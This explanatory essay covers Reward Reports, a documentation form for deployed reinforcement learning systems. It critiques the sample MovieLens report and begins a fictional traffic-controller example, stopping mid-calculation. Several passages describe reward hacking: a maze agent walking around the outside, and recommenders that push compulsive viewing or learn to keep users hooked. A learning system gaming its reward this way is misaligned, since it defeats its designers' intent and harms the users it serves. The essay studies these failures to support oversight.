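# Reward Reports and Changelogs for Reinforcement Learning Systems

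## Reinforcement learning, feedback loops and what model cards leave out

A Reward Report is a document in which the people who run a learning system record what the system is optimizing for, which feedback loops it takes part in, and what they changed, when and why. They revise it for as long as the system runs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed the form for systems already in use, such as recommenders, traffic controllers and chatbots. Each report ends in a changelog, a dated list of changes and lessons learned since the previous version. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a score, called the reward, for the results.

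By 2022, machine learning already had model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. Both work best when what they describe doesn't change. A recommender that learns from its users also changes them a little, then learns from the changed users. The case for Reward Reports rests on this feedback loop.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), the white paper that introduced Reward Reports, explains the basic terms of reinforcement learning with an imaginary phone app that plays short videos. The app starts a video when the user opens it, and moves to the next when the video ends or the user swipes. The program that picks the videos is the *agent*, and each pick is an *action*. The agent acts in an *environment*, which consists of the users, the catalogue, the rules for how one situation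 leads to the next, and the scoring. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, ideally including everything that affects what happens next. The agent has access to only part of the state. Its *observations* include which videos the user finished or skipped, but not the user's mood. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the observations. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number such as the seconds of video watched. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number.

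A developer can write a policy without machine learning. For example, the app could always play a recent video on the topic the user most often watches to the end. But users tire of one topic, and such an app never collects data on topics it has not tried. A learning agent tries videos, measures the watch time and shifts its policy toward the choices that led to more of it. It has to divide its tries between videos with high predicted watch time and videos it has little data on, which is called the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

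How far ahead the agent counts rewards is the *horizon*. With a horizon of one step, the agent plays whatever this user will watch longest right now. With a horizon of fifty it may give up some watch time to learn whether the user likes pottery. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the horizon, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a minute of viewing ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 of a minute now. If $\gamma$ is 1, it counts as a full minute.

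Most of the theory also relies on the *Markov assumption*, which holds that the present state and action are enough to forecast the next state and that the rest of the past adds nothing:

$$P(s_{t+1}=s \mid s_0,\dots,s_t,\,a_0,\dots,a_t) = P(s_{t+1}=s \mid s_t,\,a_t)$$

This assumption is nearly true for a car, because its position, its velocity and the forces on it determine where it goes next. For the video app, it depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state contains only the current clip, the assumption fails, because a person who has just watched nine football clips is more likely to swipe away the tenth than a person who has seen none. Designers usually fix this by adding the last several observations to the state, but they can add only what the app has recorded. Gilbert and colleagues list this simplification among the sources of unintended risk in systems used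 outside the laboratory.

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, trains models to make predictions. A supervised model could estimate how long someone will watch a given video, and its builders would grade it on the accuracy of its estimates. A reinforcement learning program would instead choose videos to maximize watch time, and its choices would affect the same person whose behavior supplies its data.

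### Model cards and datasheets

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The card's nine sections include intended use, training data and ethical considerations, but its core is test results broken down by group. One sample card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. The other sample card covers a classifier that rates how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them more evenly, which Mitchell and colleagues took as a reason to update the card with each release. The format caught on, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers some 32,000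 model cards.

Datasheets do the same job for data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. They wanted people to write the answers by hand so that a dataset's creators would think about what they were doing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats the datasheet as an existing standard that needs only a few more questions about security. The maintenance questions cover whether the data will change and what happens to older versions, but Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant for version tracking. They expect data that changes very often to need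 different questions, such as how many records arrive per second instead of how many there are.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every release is not enough, because the effects of a system in use keep changing and an update can undo earlier work to limit harm or spread the benefits. The toxicity card, for example, compares two versions of a classifier on a fixed set of sentences built from templates. If commenters learned to word their insults in ways the classifier missed, both versions' scores would stay the same.

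Their second reason is that a model card names the training algorithm but has no place to explain why the developers chose a learning system, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would show that they had been wrong.

Third, users often reach a model through an interface that looks the same while the model behind it changes. ChatGPT kept its name and text box as OpenAI moved it from one generation of GPT models to another, and even if each model has a card, users cannot tell from the cards which one applies today.

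These reasons are not equally strong. A dated notice of which model is behind an interface would resolve much of the last complaint, and Mitchell and colleagues already ask for each card to list a version's differences from earlier ones. A record of expectations is harder to add to a card, because it concerns a decision rather than a model. The white paper makes a related distinction between the two documents. A model card describes a part that engineers can reuse elsewhere, such as a face detector, and its main readers are other engineers. A Reward Report describes one deployment in one place, and would lose much of its meaning anywhere else.

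### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and his co-authors say a system's effects can change between updates through control, behavior and exogenous feedback, and the video app has all three.

In *control feedback*, the agent chooses its action based on the current situation. For example, when a user swipes away two cooking clips, the agent plays a comedy clip next. Its policy stays the same and only the input changes, much as a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room has cooled.

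*Behavior feedback* runs from results to the policy. Overnight the company retrains the agent on the day's watch times, and in the morning the same two swipes may lead to a different clip. The data for this retraining come from the choices of earlier policies, so if the app seldom showed a topic, the agent has little data from which to learn that people like it. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that the current policy, the stored data and the environment all shape one another, which makes it hard to trace a failure or a success back to its cause. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the result. The white paper includes the question of who is responsible for what a person sees after they watch violent extremist videos and the app learns to offer more of them.

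*Exogenous feedback* passes through the world outside the system. Video makers notice what the app promotes and make more of it, perhaps with more outrage or conspiracy. The designers had treated the catalogue as a given, but their own recommender now partly shapes it. Lambert and colleagues give the parallel case of a news recommender that rewards clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait headlines. Statisticians use a broader term, distribution shift, for any case in which new data stop resembling the old. Exogenous feedback covers only the shifts that the system itself causes.

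The mechanism is plausible and the incentives are plain, but the size of the effect in practice was unsettled when the white paper was written. The white paper cites press investigations into radicalization on YouTube and a figure that over 70 percent of views came from recommended videos. That figure shows how much influence a recommender could have, but it does not separate the recommender's effect from what viewers wanted anyway. The white paper also acknowledges that academic research had only begun to study platforms of this size.

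If video makers respond to the app, its designers could in principle write that response into the reward. An agent able to predict the response could take it into account, and the effect would then count as control or behavior feedback. The agent would need observations rich enough to detect the response and a horizon long enough to include it. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that designers can meet both conditions for everything that matters. A video maker may take months to change style, and also considers advertisers and rival apps that the agent never observes. Designers also cannot list every possible effect beforehand. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that exogenous feedback is unavoidable in practice.

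This is a practical argument, not a proof of impossibility. It is partly a matter of definition, because exogenous feedback is whatever the specification leaves out. When a designer brings one effect into the specification, that effect stops being exogenous, but others remain so. For example, one simulation study that the white paper cites gave a recommender a longer horizon so that it would account for the satisfaction of the people who supply the content.

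Moving the boundary carries a risk, though. A recommender that can predict when someone is about to leave can also learn to stop them. Gilbert and colleagues fear that this would blur the difference between videos a person values and videos that keep a person hooked. So even where an outside effect could be included in the reward, it may be wiser to leave it out and have people watch for it. Someone then has to document any effect that the reward cannot or should not cover, and check on it later.

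### The 2022 white paper

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* in February 2022 for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. The paper mainly argues that risk arises earlier in reinforcement learning systems than in ordinary classifiers. Concerns about a classifier center on its outputs, such as whether its decisions are fair, whereas much of the risk in a reinforcement learning system is already present in how the designers specified the task. The paper singles out four design choices.

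*Scoping the horizon* means deciding how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles away, and anger the drivers behind it. A longer horizon also needs more information from more people, which creates a risk the white paper calls inappropriate flow, where information passes between parties who would not normally share it.

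*Defining rewards* is the choice with the best-known failure, reward hacking, in which an agent scores well under the reward function without doing what its designers wanted. The white paper's example is a maze. The designer rewards the agent for being close to the exit:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = -\lVert \vec{x}_t - \vec{x}_d \rVert^2$$

where $\vec{x}_t$ is the agent's position and $\vec{x}_d$ the destination. Nothing in the formula mentions going *through* the maze, so an agent that can walk around the outside will do so. Designers can test for such surprises by removing one term of the reward at a time and watching how the behavior changes. That may still leave several workable rewards which embody different ideas of the task. To train a robot to clean dishes, the white paper suggests, a designer has to know whether the job is more like building a dishwasher or more like teaching a child to wash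 up.

*Pruning information* means deciding what the agent gets to observe. A car that keeps a standard distance from other road users is far easier to train than one that tracks pedestrians' eyes to guess whether they will step off the curb. But the simpler car leaves pedestrians more responsible for their own safety. The white paper calls this regulatory capture, a term economists use for agencies that come to serve the industry they oversee, though it fits a little loosely here. The worry is that once one company's cars fill the streets, traffic will in practice be defined as whatever their sensors can detect, and public agencies will start to redesign roads to suit that definition.

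*Training multiple agents* is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people or programs act strategically to meet it. Agents that learn to anticipate one another can adjust faster than any regulator can step in. One example in the paper is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value.

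The white paper then identifies a leading risk in each of three policy domains. In social media the risk is reward hacking, with compulsive use standing in for enjoyment. In road transport it is the kind of capture just described, for example a car at a four-way stop that registers the distance to other vehicles but ignores hand gestures, horns and the direction in which people are looking. In energy the risk is Goodhart's law. This domain looks safer because physics governs the flow of electricity, and a consensus on what the grid is for would remove much of the danger. But the white paper also describes a 2016 blackout in South Australia. Extreme weather and falling wind output cut the state's supply, and the grid automatically drew more power from neighboring Victoria. This overloaded the link between the two states, which cut South Australia off and blacked it out. The white paper does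 not present the blackout as a case of reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of how often learning systems would fail in this way, but it does show automatic control running into behavior by market participants that its designers had not accounted for.

Reward Reports were the proposed remedy. Regulators and courts could use them to see which alternatives the designers had considered and what harm they could have foreseen. The white paper matches control feedback to antitrust law, behavior feedback to liability law and exogenous feedback to administrative law.

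The white paper is inconsistent about when Reward Reports should be written. One passage proposes them as documentation from before deployment, but a table a page later places them both before and after, and places model cards and datasheets only after. The white paper also refers to "living documents" and lists a changelog among the contents. The later paper puts more emphasis on updating. It treats the changelog as the key difference from other documentation and aims to dissolve the line between specifying a system beforehand and evaluating it afterward. This shift follows from the authors' own account of exogenous feedback, since a document finished before launch will miss the effects that matter most if designers cannot foresee them.

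### Systems that people merely retrain

Few large recommender systems in 2022 used reinforcement learning in the strict sense. As the white paper acknowledges, most relied on supervised models, which engineers retrained on fresh data, and on hand-written rules for turning predictions into choices. The proposal covers these systems too.

Supervised learning is formally a special case of reinforcement learning, in which accuracy is the reward and the horizon is a single step. The more important reason to treat a deployed predictive system as reinforcement learning is practical. Once a company acts on its predictions and retrains on what people did next, it has created a feedback loop, whatever its engineers call their method. The white paper calls this "human-driven RL", because the engineers who decide when to retrain and what to measure do by hand what a reinforcement learning algorithm does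 automatically. In its example, thumbnails with celebrities in them predict clicks well at first, so the recommender promotes them. Makers of poor videos then start adding celebrities to their thumbnails, and the prediction becomes unreliable. Retraining corrects the model for a while, and then the cycle starts again.

Treating even a simple recommender as a reinforcement learning system can raise questions that a description of its accuracy would not. MovieLens, a film recommender that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, ranks films by a weighted sum of predicted rating (90%) and recent popularity (10%), and it never plans beyond the next page of results. In their sample report, Gilbert and colleagues interpret it as a policy with a horizon of one, which leads them to ask about its effects beyond that horizon. They judge that MovieLens probably has little effect on what people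 like, but note that its data could not show whether it does, because they record when a user rated a film and not when the user watched it.

Reading other simplified methods the same way shows what they leave out. A *contextual bandit*, a method common in advertising, picks an action to suit each user and learns from the reward, but treats the next user's situation as unaffected by that action. It therefore cannot plan to manipulate anyone over a series of visits, but it also doesn't account for any lasting change it causes. *Offline* reinforcement learning learns from stored records without trying anything new, which leaves less room for reward hacking but makes it more vulnerable to changes in the world since the records were made. For both methods, Gilbert and colleagues want the report to cover what the method leaves out and how people will monitor it.

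Describing chatbots in reinforcement learning terms comes close to stretching those terms too far. Gilbert and colleagues treat the conversation so far as the state, the chatbot's replies as actions and the user's answers as the dynamics, though they acknowledge that language models are not strictly Markovian. They also equate the horizon with the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. But the horizon is how far into the future rewards are counted, and a model can have a very long context window without planning ahead. They also group the training loss and users' thumbs-up votes together as one source of reward, although these enter at different stages and different people decide how to use them. A report that refers to "the reward" of such a system could therefore hide decisions it is meant to record.

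The analogy with reinforcement learning fits even less well when a person makes the final decision. A clinical system may recommend a drug, but a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. Gilbert and colleagues cite a finding that doctors are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when it comes with a paragraph of reasoning, an effect that is hard to describe in terms of states, actions and rewards. They expect the form to be most useful for data-driven systems whose actions take effect automatically, but they think its questions could help elsewhere too. That seems right, as long as whoever fills in the report uses the vocabulary to prompt questions and not to describe how the system works.

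Both 2022 texts allow for some learned parts. A reward may come from a trained model, and MuZero, the DeepMind game-playing program in one of the sample reports, learned its own model of how its games unfold. People still chose MuZero's games and decided what counted as winning. Models now also write training environments for other models, including the tasks and rewards, which Gilbert and colleagues did not have in mind.

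## What a Reward Report asks, part by part

A Reward Report has 26 questions in six parts. Gilbert and colleagues presented them at a workshop in 2022 and kept them in the longer 2023 text.

| Part | Questions |
|---|---|
| System details | who deploys the system and who completes the report; dates of the reward; contact for feedback; other resources |
| Optimization intent | goal; performance metrics; oversight metrics; known failure modes |
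| Institutional interface | roles the system takes over; stakeholders; explanations and transparency; recourse |
| Implementation | reward; environment; measurement; algorithm; data flow; limitations; engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | evaluation environment; offline results; validity; performance standards |
| System maintenance | reporting cadence; update triggers; changelog |

Most of the questions are for the designer, and the template does not divide them among an organization's staff. An engineer could complete the implementation part alone, but would need help from managers or lawyers to describe what recourse people have. An outsider can also attempt a report from published material. Gilbert and colleagues did this for MovieLens, using a history of the project that Maxwell Harper and Joseph Konstan of the University of Minnesota published in 2015. MovieLens is a favorable case because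 it is simple and unusually well documented, but some of the answers are still thin.

### System details

An administrator could fill in this part in a few minutes, but the question about dates needs care. It covers the period when *this reward function* is in use, which may be much shorter than the system's life. Exact dates let someone investigating a complaint tell which reward function was in use at the time.

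The MovieLens report gives its date as August 1997, the month the site opened. But in the next part, Gilbert and colleagues write that popularity became part of the reward only in version 4.0, released in November 2014. A reader who trusted the earlier date would think the reward formula was seventeen years older than it is. The template also requires the name of whoever completed the report. The MovieLens report names only GroupLens, the research group that runs the site, so a reader could easily assume that GroupLens wrote it.

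A company could answer the contact question by listing a general mailbox that nobody has to reply to. MovieLens has separate addresses for different problems and a forum where readers can see whether anyone replied.

### Optimization intent

In this part, the people who chose the objective must explain it in ordinary words and defend it. They describe the system's purpose and horizon, and say why they use a learning system instead of a fixed model or a hand-written rule. For MovieLens, the reasons are that tastes are too personal to write rules for and that retraining keeps up with new films and changing tastes. An outsider can compare these reasons with what the system does. This wouldn't be possible if the answer only praised personalization, because no behavior could contradict such praise.

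*Performance metrics* are the quantities that enter the reward, along with any others that designers use to tune the system. The MovieLens reward has two. The site ranks film $i$ for user $u$ by the score

$$0.9\cdot \mathrm{rank}(\hat r_{ui}) + 0.1\cdot \mathrm{rank}(p_i)$$

where $\hat r_{ui}$ is the rating the model predicts and $p_i$ is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. The function *rank* turns each quantity into a position among all films, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

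Suppose film A has a rank of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.10 for popularity, while film B has 0.90 and 0.80. Their scores are:

$$A:\; 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.865$$
$$B:\; 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.890$$

The model predicts that the user will like A better, but the site lists B first. Even with a weight of one tenth, popularity puts B ahead of A whenever B's lead in popularity is more than nine times its deficit in predicted rating. The lead can be as large as 1, so popularity can make up for a deficit of almost one ninth of the ranking, or about 3,300 places in a catalogue of 30,000 films.

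An outsider can do this arithmetic only because the answer includes the formula. "We balance relevance and popularity" would also pass as an answer, but it wouldn't give an outsider enough information to do the calculation.

The template also asks for the reasons behind each metric and weight, and the MovieLens report is weaker on this. Gilbert and colleagues cite evidence that the blend makes users more satisfied, but the study they rely on for technical details, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues' *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), makes the same claim without figures or a reference. Outsiders therefore can't check whether 0.1 is a better weight than 0.05 or 0.2. The study also gives some reason to question the weight. Of 3,005 MovieLens users who could switch between algorithms, 748 did, and the largest group of them settled on the one that recommended the least popular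 films. Ekstrand and colleagues caution that they have no direct evidence that users chose it for that reason.

An *oversight metric* is a quantity that people watch but keep out of the reward. The template's example is a difference in performance between demographic groups. Designers have to explain why the metric is outside the reward and why it needs watching. One good reason to leave a quantity out is to keep it as an independent check, because reward hacking makes a rise in the reward weak evidence that things are going well. In a hypothetical traffic report from the same paper, the reward covers speed and the gaps between cars, while officials separately watch how many vehicles get through. If the controller kept traffic smooth by holding some drivers back, officials could see this in the vehicle count.

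The oversight metrics for MovieLens are the numbers of users, films and ratings, the monthly active users, and the logins per user. Gilbert and colleagues explain that these indicate how the system is operating overall and are not targets. They would show that people were leaving the site, but not that recommendations were narrowing to the same few films or that predictions were worse for some groups than for others. The share of each week's ratings that goes to the hundred most-rated films would be more informative, and GroupLens could calculate it from its existing data.

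The division between the two kinds of metric is easy to abuse. Suppose a company lists daily users as an oversight metric but withdraws every update that lowers the number. Its staff are then using the number to tune the system by hand, which makes it a performance metric under the template's definition. To detect this, an outsider would need to know which updates the company withdrew and why.

The question about *known failure modes* covers past cases of reward hacking or misalignment "in the domain at stake", and what the current system does to avoid them. A good answer therefore includes other systems, and describes what went wrong, how people noticed, which remedies they considered and which they chose. For a film recommender, the obvious failures to discuss are clickbait and compulsive viewing, both raised as concerns in the 2022 white paper, even if only to explain why a noncommercial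 site is less exposed to them.

The MovieLens answer is that nobody has observed any such instance. That covers only one site, while the question asks about the whole domain. Gilbert and colleagues add that search terms and a choice of models let users find films even when the predictions are wrong. But wrong predictions are a different problem from reward hacking, since the site would still move some films up for having many ratings even if the model predicted every rating perfectly. "None observed" is probably the easiest evasive answer on the form, because it is true for anyone who hasn't looked. An outsider should ask what signs the operators were looking for, and in which data.

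### Institutional interface

This part is about who gains or loses authority when a system goes into use. Managers have to complete it, preferably with help from the people affected, since engineers may not know who complains or to whom. A city that put a learning system in charge of its traffic signals, for example, would have to explain which decisions its officials no longer make. A good list of stakeholders also gives each group a role in later versions of the report, and an outsider can check this by asking the people listed.

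MovieLens replaced EachMovie, a recommendation site that the computer company DEC closed in 1997, so it displaced little authority. The stakeholders include its users, the GroupLens researchers and researchers elsewhere who use its published ratings. Gilbert and colleagues leave out film producers because the site is too small to affect them much. That seems fair, but any operator could make the same judgment about itself, and they don't specify how large the site would have to become before the judgment needed revisiting.

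On transparency, they note that MovieLens displays its predicted ratings, that the ranking formula is easy to understand, that research papers document the models, and that researchers answer questions on the forum. But Ekstrand and colleagues report that the site gave its algorithms code names and described both "Warrior" and "Wizard" as "based on ratings". When users asked what the difference was, the researchers withheld the answer for the sake of their experiment. A report can therefore accurately list several ways for users to get explanations even when researchers are declining to answer a direct question.

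The recourse question is whether people can contest what the system does. MovieLens users can rate more films, switch algorithms or post a suggestion. These are mostly ways to adjust their own recommendations. The answer identifies nobody who has to consider a complaint. Switching algorithms also does not remove the popularity term, because the site blends it into every algorithm's rankings.

The paper's summary of the form also lists "computation footprint" in this part, but the form has no question about it. A developer could therefore complete the form without disclosing how much energy the system uses.

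### Implementation

Engineers answer these seven questions, ideally in enough detail for another engineer to predict what a change to the system would do. The MovieLens report identifies two possible biases in its answer to the measurement question but gives evidence about only one. MovieLens users rate films by clicking on stars, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that people may be anchoring on the predicted rating or on the legend that used to explain what each number of stars meant. They add that ratings followed the same broad pattern after the site removed the legend in 2014, which is evidence only about the legend. The same redesign let users enter their own ratings on the graphic that displays the prediction. If seeing the prediction moves users' ratings toward it, the model will look more accurate than it is.

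The algorithm question covers the form of the policy, the learning method and any alternatives the designers tried. For some years MovieLens predicted ratings by finding users with similar tastes. In 2003 it switched to item-item collaborative filtering, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. Since 2014 users have been able to choose among several methods, including matrix factorization, which represents each user and film as a short list of learned numbers.

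Under data flow, designers have to explain how often they retrain each component and why. A new MovieLens rating changes that user's predictions at once, but the site updates its models' parameters "less frequently". The answer gives no number, so this could mean every night or every year, and readers may miss the omission unless they go back to the question.

Answering the limitations question means justifying the modeling choices. Gilbert and colleagues defend the horizon of one by arguing that a ranking which depended on earlier visits would make the catalogue harder to navigate.

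Their most candid answer is under "engineering tricks", meaning design details with a surprisingly strong effect. Until 2003, new users had to rate five films before they received recommendations. Item-item filtering needed more data, so GroupLens raised the minimum to 15. New users took an average of 6.8 minutes to reach it, and 12.6% never did. Even with 15 ratings, the benefit was doubtful. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* describes a test on past ratings in which item-item filtering needed at least 13 ratings to predict better than a film's plain average. With 19, it still did worse than an average adjusted for the user. In 2014 the site dropped the requirement and had new users choose among groups of films instead.

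The report does not list this episode under known failure modes, where it would have fitted well. The episode also suggests a missing oversight metric, the share of newcomers who finish signing up. The reward could not reflect the 12.6%, because people who gave up never received a personalized ranking.

#### Inside the optimization or left as drift

The environment question is the hardest to answer well. Designers describe the states, observations and actions, then sort the ways the situation can change into two groups. A change is inside the optimization if the system takes account of how its own actions contribute to it, and all other changes are outside, as *drift*. Designers also record any gaps they have found between what they assumed and what happened.

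For MovieLens, an action is a page of ten films, and the observations are a user's search terms and ratings. Gilbert and colleagues name three sources of change, which are new films, users joining and leaving, and shifting tastes. With a horizon of one, all three count as drift. They defend this choice by arguing that MovieLens does not aim to change what people watch and that outside causes are more likely to explain any changes.

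This defense is weaker than it looks, because a system can have effects that nobody intended. A site with 250,000 users plausibly has little influence on taste, since those users hear about films everywhere else, but the report doesn't measure that influence, and the data are too coarse to show whether there is an effect.

The list also omits a source of change in the reward itself, the count of recent ratings. The following is an inference from the formula and other answers in the report, not a measured result. If MovieLens displays a film near the top of many pages, more users notice it, and some who have already seen it rate it. Those ratings raise the film's recent count and its popularity rank, so the site displays it higher for other people. Gilbert and colleagues describe the main link under data flow, where they write that people rate only films that appear on a page and that they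 have watched, and that the site affects both.

In the earlier example, film B outranks film A only while B's popularity rank is above 0.55. If enough people rate B because they saw it at the top of a page, its rank stays above that level, and A stays second for a user who would probably have preferred it.

This can happen without any change in users' tastes. The missing viewing dates also matter less here, because this loop depends on ratings, which have timestamps. GroupLens also logs page views and has randomly assigned users to algorithms before. It could remove the popularity term for a random group of users and compare which films they go on to rate.

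There is some evidence for the first step of the loop, that what the site displays affects what people rate. The MovieLens team left users with fewer than 20 ratings out of its published datasets, and one of its reasons, quoted in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, was that the procedure for new users biased which films they rated first. This does not show that the popularity term reinforces itself. The loop may well be weak, because popularity has only a tenth of the weight and users who search by year or genre see a different list.

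The strength and speed of the loop also depend on the period over which $p_i$ counts ratings, which is in dispute. The Reward Report gives ten days, while Ekstrand and colleagues give 365. A ten-day count could respond to a new display within a week, but a 365-day count would barely change in that time. Ekstrand and colleagues also count 24 films to a page, where the Reward Report has ten. Their data run from November 2014 to March 2015, the dates of the last two versions in the changelog, so the site may have changed in between or one account may be mistaken.

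The popularity count is hard to place in either category because it is part of the reward, but the site does not plan for how its own pages affect it. Designers would give a fuller answer if they stated, for each quantity in the reward, whether the system can influence it and whether the optimization accounts for that influence. As the question is written, they can satisfy it by listing only the sources of drift that seem harmless.

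### Evaluation

The designer also answers this part, so an outsider cannot rely on the verdict and needs enough detail to repeat the tests. The template distinguishes *offline* tests, which use simulations or stored data, from *online* tests on real users. It also distinguishes fixed test data from data that change over time. Designers must then explain how far the offline results apply to the system in use.

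GroupLens tests its models on stored ratings. It measures the size of the prediction errors, whether the top recommendations include films the user actually rated, how varied the lists are and how popular the films on them are. These tests can guide the choice of models, so the report also lists them among the performance metrics. However, Smucker and Chamani (2025) explain that a test on existing ratings makes recommending popular films look better than it should, because people are more likely to have rated those films. Such a test would therefore tend to favor including a popularity term in the MovieLens formula whether or not users benefited.

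Gilbert and colleagues mention biases in the data but conclude that the system appears to work well and has shown no unexpected behavior. Ekstrand and colleagues' study of algorithm switching is more useful. Item-item filtering was best at placing a user's recently rated films among the top 24, yet more users settled on matrix factorization. The offline measures predicted which algorithm a person would choose no better than the algorithms' overall popularity did.

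The last question is which standards of performance and safety the system has to meet, where they come from and how anyone verifies them. The MovieLens answer is "N/A". This may be reasonable for a research site that recommends films, but a report on a system that sets drug doses could give the same answer. A sentence explaining why no standard applies would at least give outsiders a reason they could dispute.

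### System maintenance

Whoever runs the system after launch sets a schedule for revising the report, names the events that require an earlier revision, and keeps the changelog. The MovieLens report is due for an update with every major change to the site. Researchers will also revisit the design if they see a "large change" in the oversight metrics or if "many users" are dissatisfied. Because neither threshold has a number, an outsider cannot tell when the researchers have missed a revision.

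The changelog has thirteen entries.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | August 1997 | first release |
| 0.1 | April 1998 | dataset of 100,000 ratings |
| 1.0 | September 1999 | new interface |
| 1.1 | November 1999 | more users after press coverage; recommender from the company Net Perceptions |
| 2.0 | February 2000 | new interface; more film information and reviews |
| 3.0 | February 2003 | new interface; item-item filtering; half-star ratings; 15-rating minimum; dataset of 1 million ratings |
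| 3.1 | June 2005 | discussion forums |
| 3.2 | September 2008 | users can add films |
| 3.3 | January 2009 | dataset of 10 million ratings |
| 3.4 | Spring 2009 | posters and plot summaries from Netflix |
| 3.5 | January 2012 | new software for item-item filtering |
| 4.0 | November 2014 | new interface; choice of recommenders; ratings by clicking on stars; no legend or 15-rating minimum; film information from The Movie Database |
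| 4.1 | March 2015 | dataset of 20 million ratings; two further datasets that GroupLens will keep updating |

Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed this record from the published history, although it reads like a report that someone had maintained for eighteen years. Its "last update" is dated seven years before their proposal. A reconstruction can show what changed and when, but seldom what people expected a change to do before they made it.

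The entries also give almost no reasons or lessons, although the template calls for both. Some reasons appear elsewhere in the report. For instance, half-star ratings were the most common request in a user survey. The entry for version 4.0 mentions stars, posters and plot summaries but omits the popularity term, the only change to the reward formula in the report.

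## How the changelog works: a traffic controller over six versions

A list of releases like the one for MovieLens could come from almost any software project. Gilbert and colleagues want a changelog to do more, and they use a fictional deployment to show how. In it, California's transport department lets a learning system manage traffic around a freeway exit and goes through six versions of its Reward Report in eight months. The department, the cities and the road are real.

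### Cadence, triggers and entries

The *reporting cadence* is how often people return to the report even if nothing seems to have happened, so that they can notice slow changes that would never set off an alarm. They also have to explain how they chose the interval. An *update trigger* is an event that brings them back sooner because it can't wait until the next scheduled date, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one. Gilbert and colleagues had already asked in the white paper for each report to state the conditions under which it should be revised.

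Each changelog entry must explain a change in light of earlier versions of the report. Developers can also revise older kinds of documentation, but often have no reason to. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* notes that developers are meant to complete such documentation when they create a model or dataset, and that they then don't update it as the model becomes part of a changing system.

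Gilbert and colleagues' sample report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, gives the most exact instructions for a changelog entry. At each update, the designers should ask whether their metrics still capture what is happening, and move a quantity between the performance and oversight lists if necessary. They should also compare the system's behavior with what they had assumed, write down how they expect it to behave after the next scheduled change, and check that expectation at the following update.

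This is why Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from other documentation. It works a little like a scientist registering a prediction before an experiment. A dated prediction makes it harder for people to persuade themselves afterward that they expected the results. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes Reward Reports as a whole similarly, as a set of prompts that force designers to state their expectations and keep assessing the system after launch.

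The traffic controller's changelog is the fullest of the four examples. The BlenderBot report had no updates to record as of January 2023, and the changelog for MuZero reads "N/A". In the MovieLens changelog, version 4.0 reverses a decision from version 3.0 by dropping the 15-rating minimum, but the entry gives no reason.

### The controller and its reward

The controller is meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that form when one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the slowdown travels backward through the traffic. The example builds on existing simulation research. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) presented a framework for training and comparing reinforcement learning controllers for traffic. *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen) then reported that such controllers removed the waves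 almost completely on a simulated straight road when only 10% of the vehicles were connected and autonomous, and made them much smaller and less frequent at 2.5%.

In the hypothetical deployment, the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) runs the controller where State Route 24 meets Telegraph Avenue, near the border of Oakland and Berkeley. Autonomous cars that enter the area subscribe over the mobile phone network and receive recommended accelerations, though each car keeps control of its own driving. The controller cannot direct other drivers, but a few cars driving steadily can keep the traffic behind them from bunching up.

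At each step of the simulation, the controller receives this reward:

$$r = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v| - \alpha \sum_i \max(h_{\max} - h_i,\, 0)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the traffic as a whole and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, 25 meters per second. The headway $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between autonomous car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The headway limit $h_{\max}$ is 1 second, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

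The first term is a constant that the controller earns at every step. A collision ends the simulation, so the controller loses all the reward from the remaining steps. The second term penalizes traffic for moving faster or slower than the desired speed, and the third penalizes autonomous cars for following too closely.

Suppose that traffic is moving at 20 meters per second and three autonomous cars have headways of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 seconds. Then:

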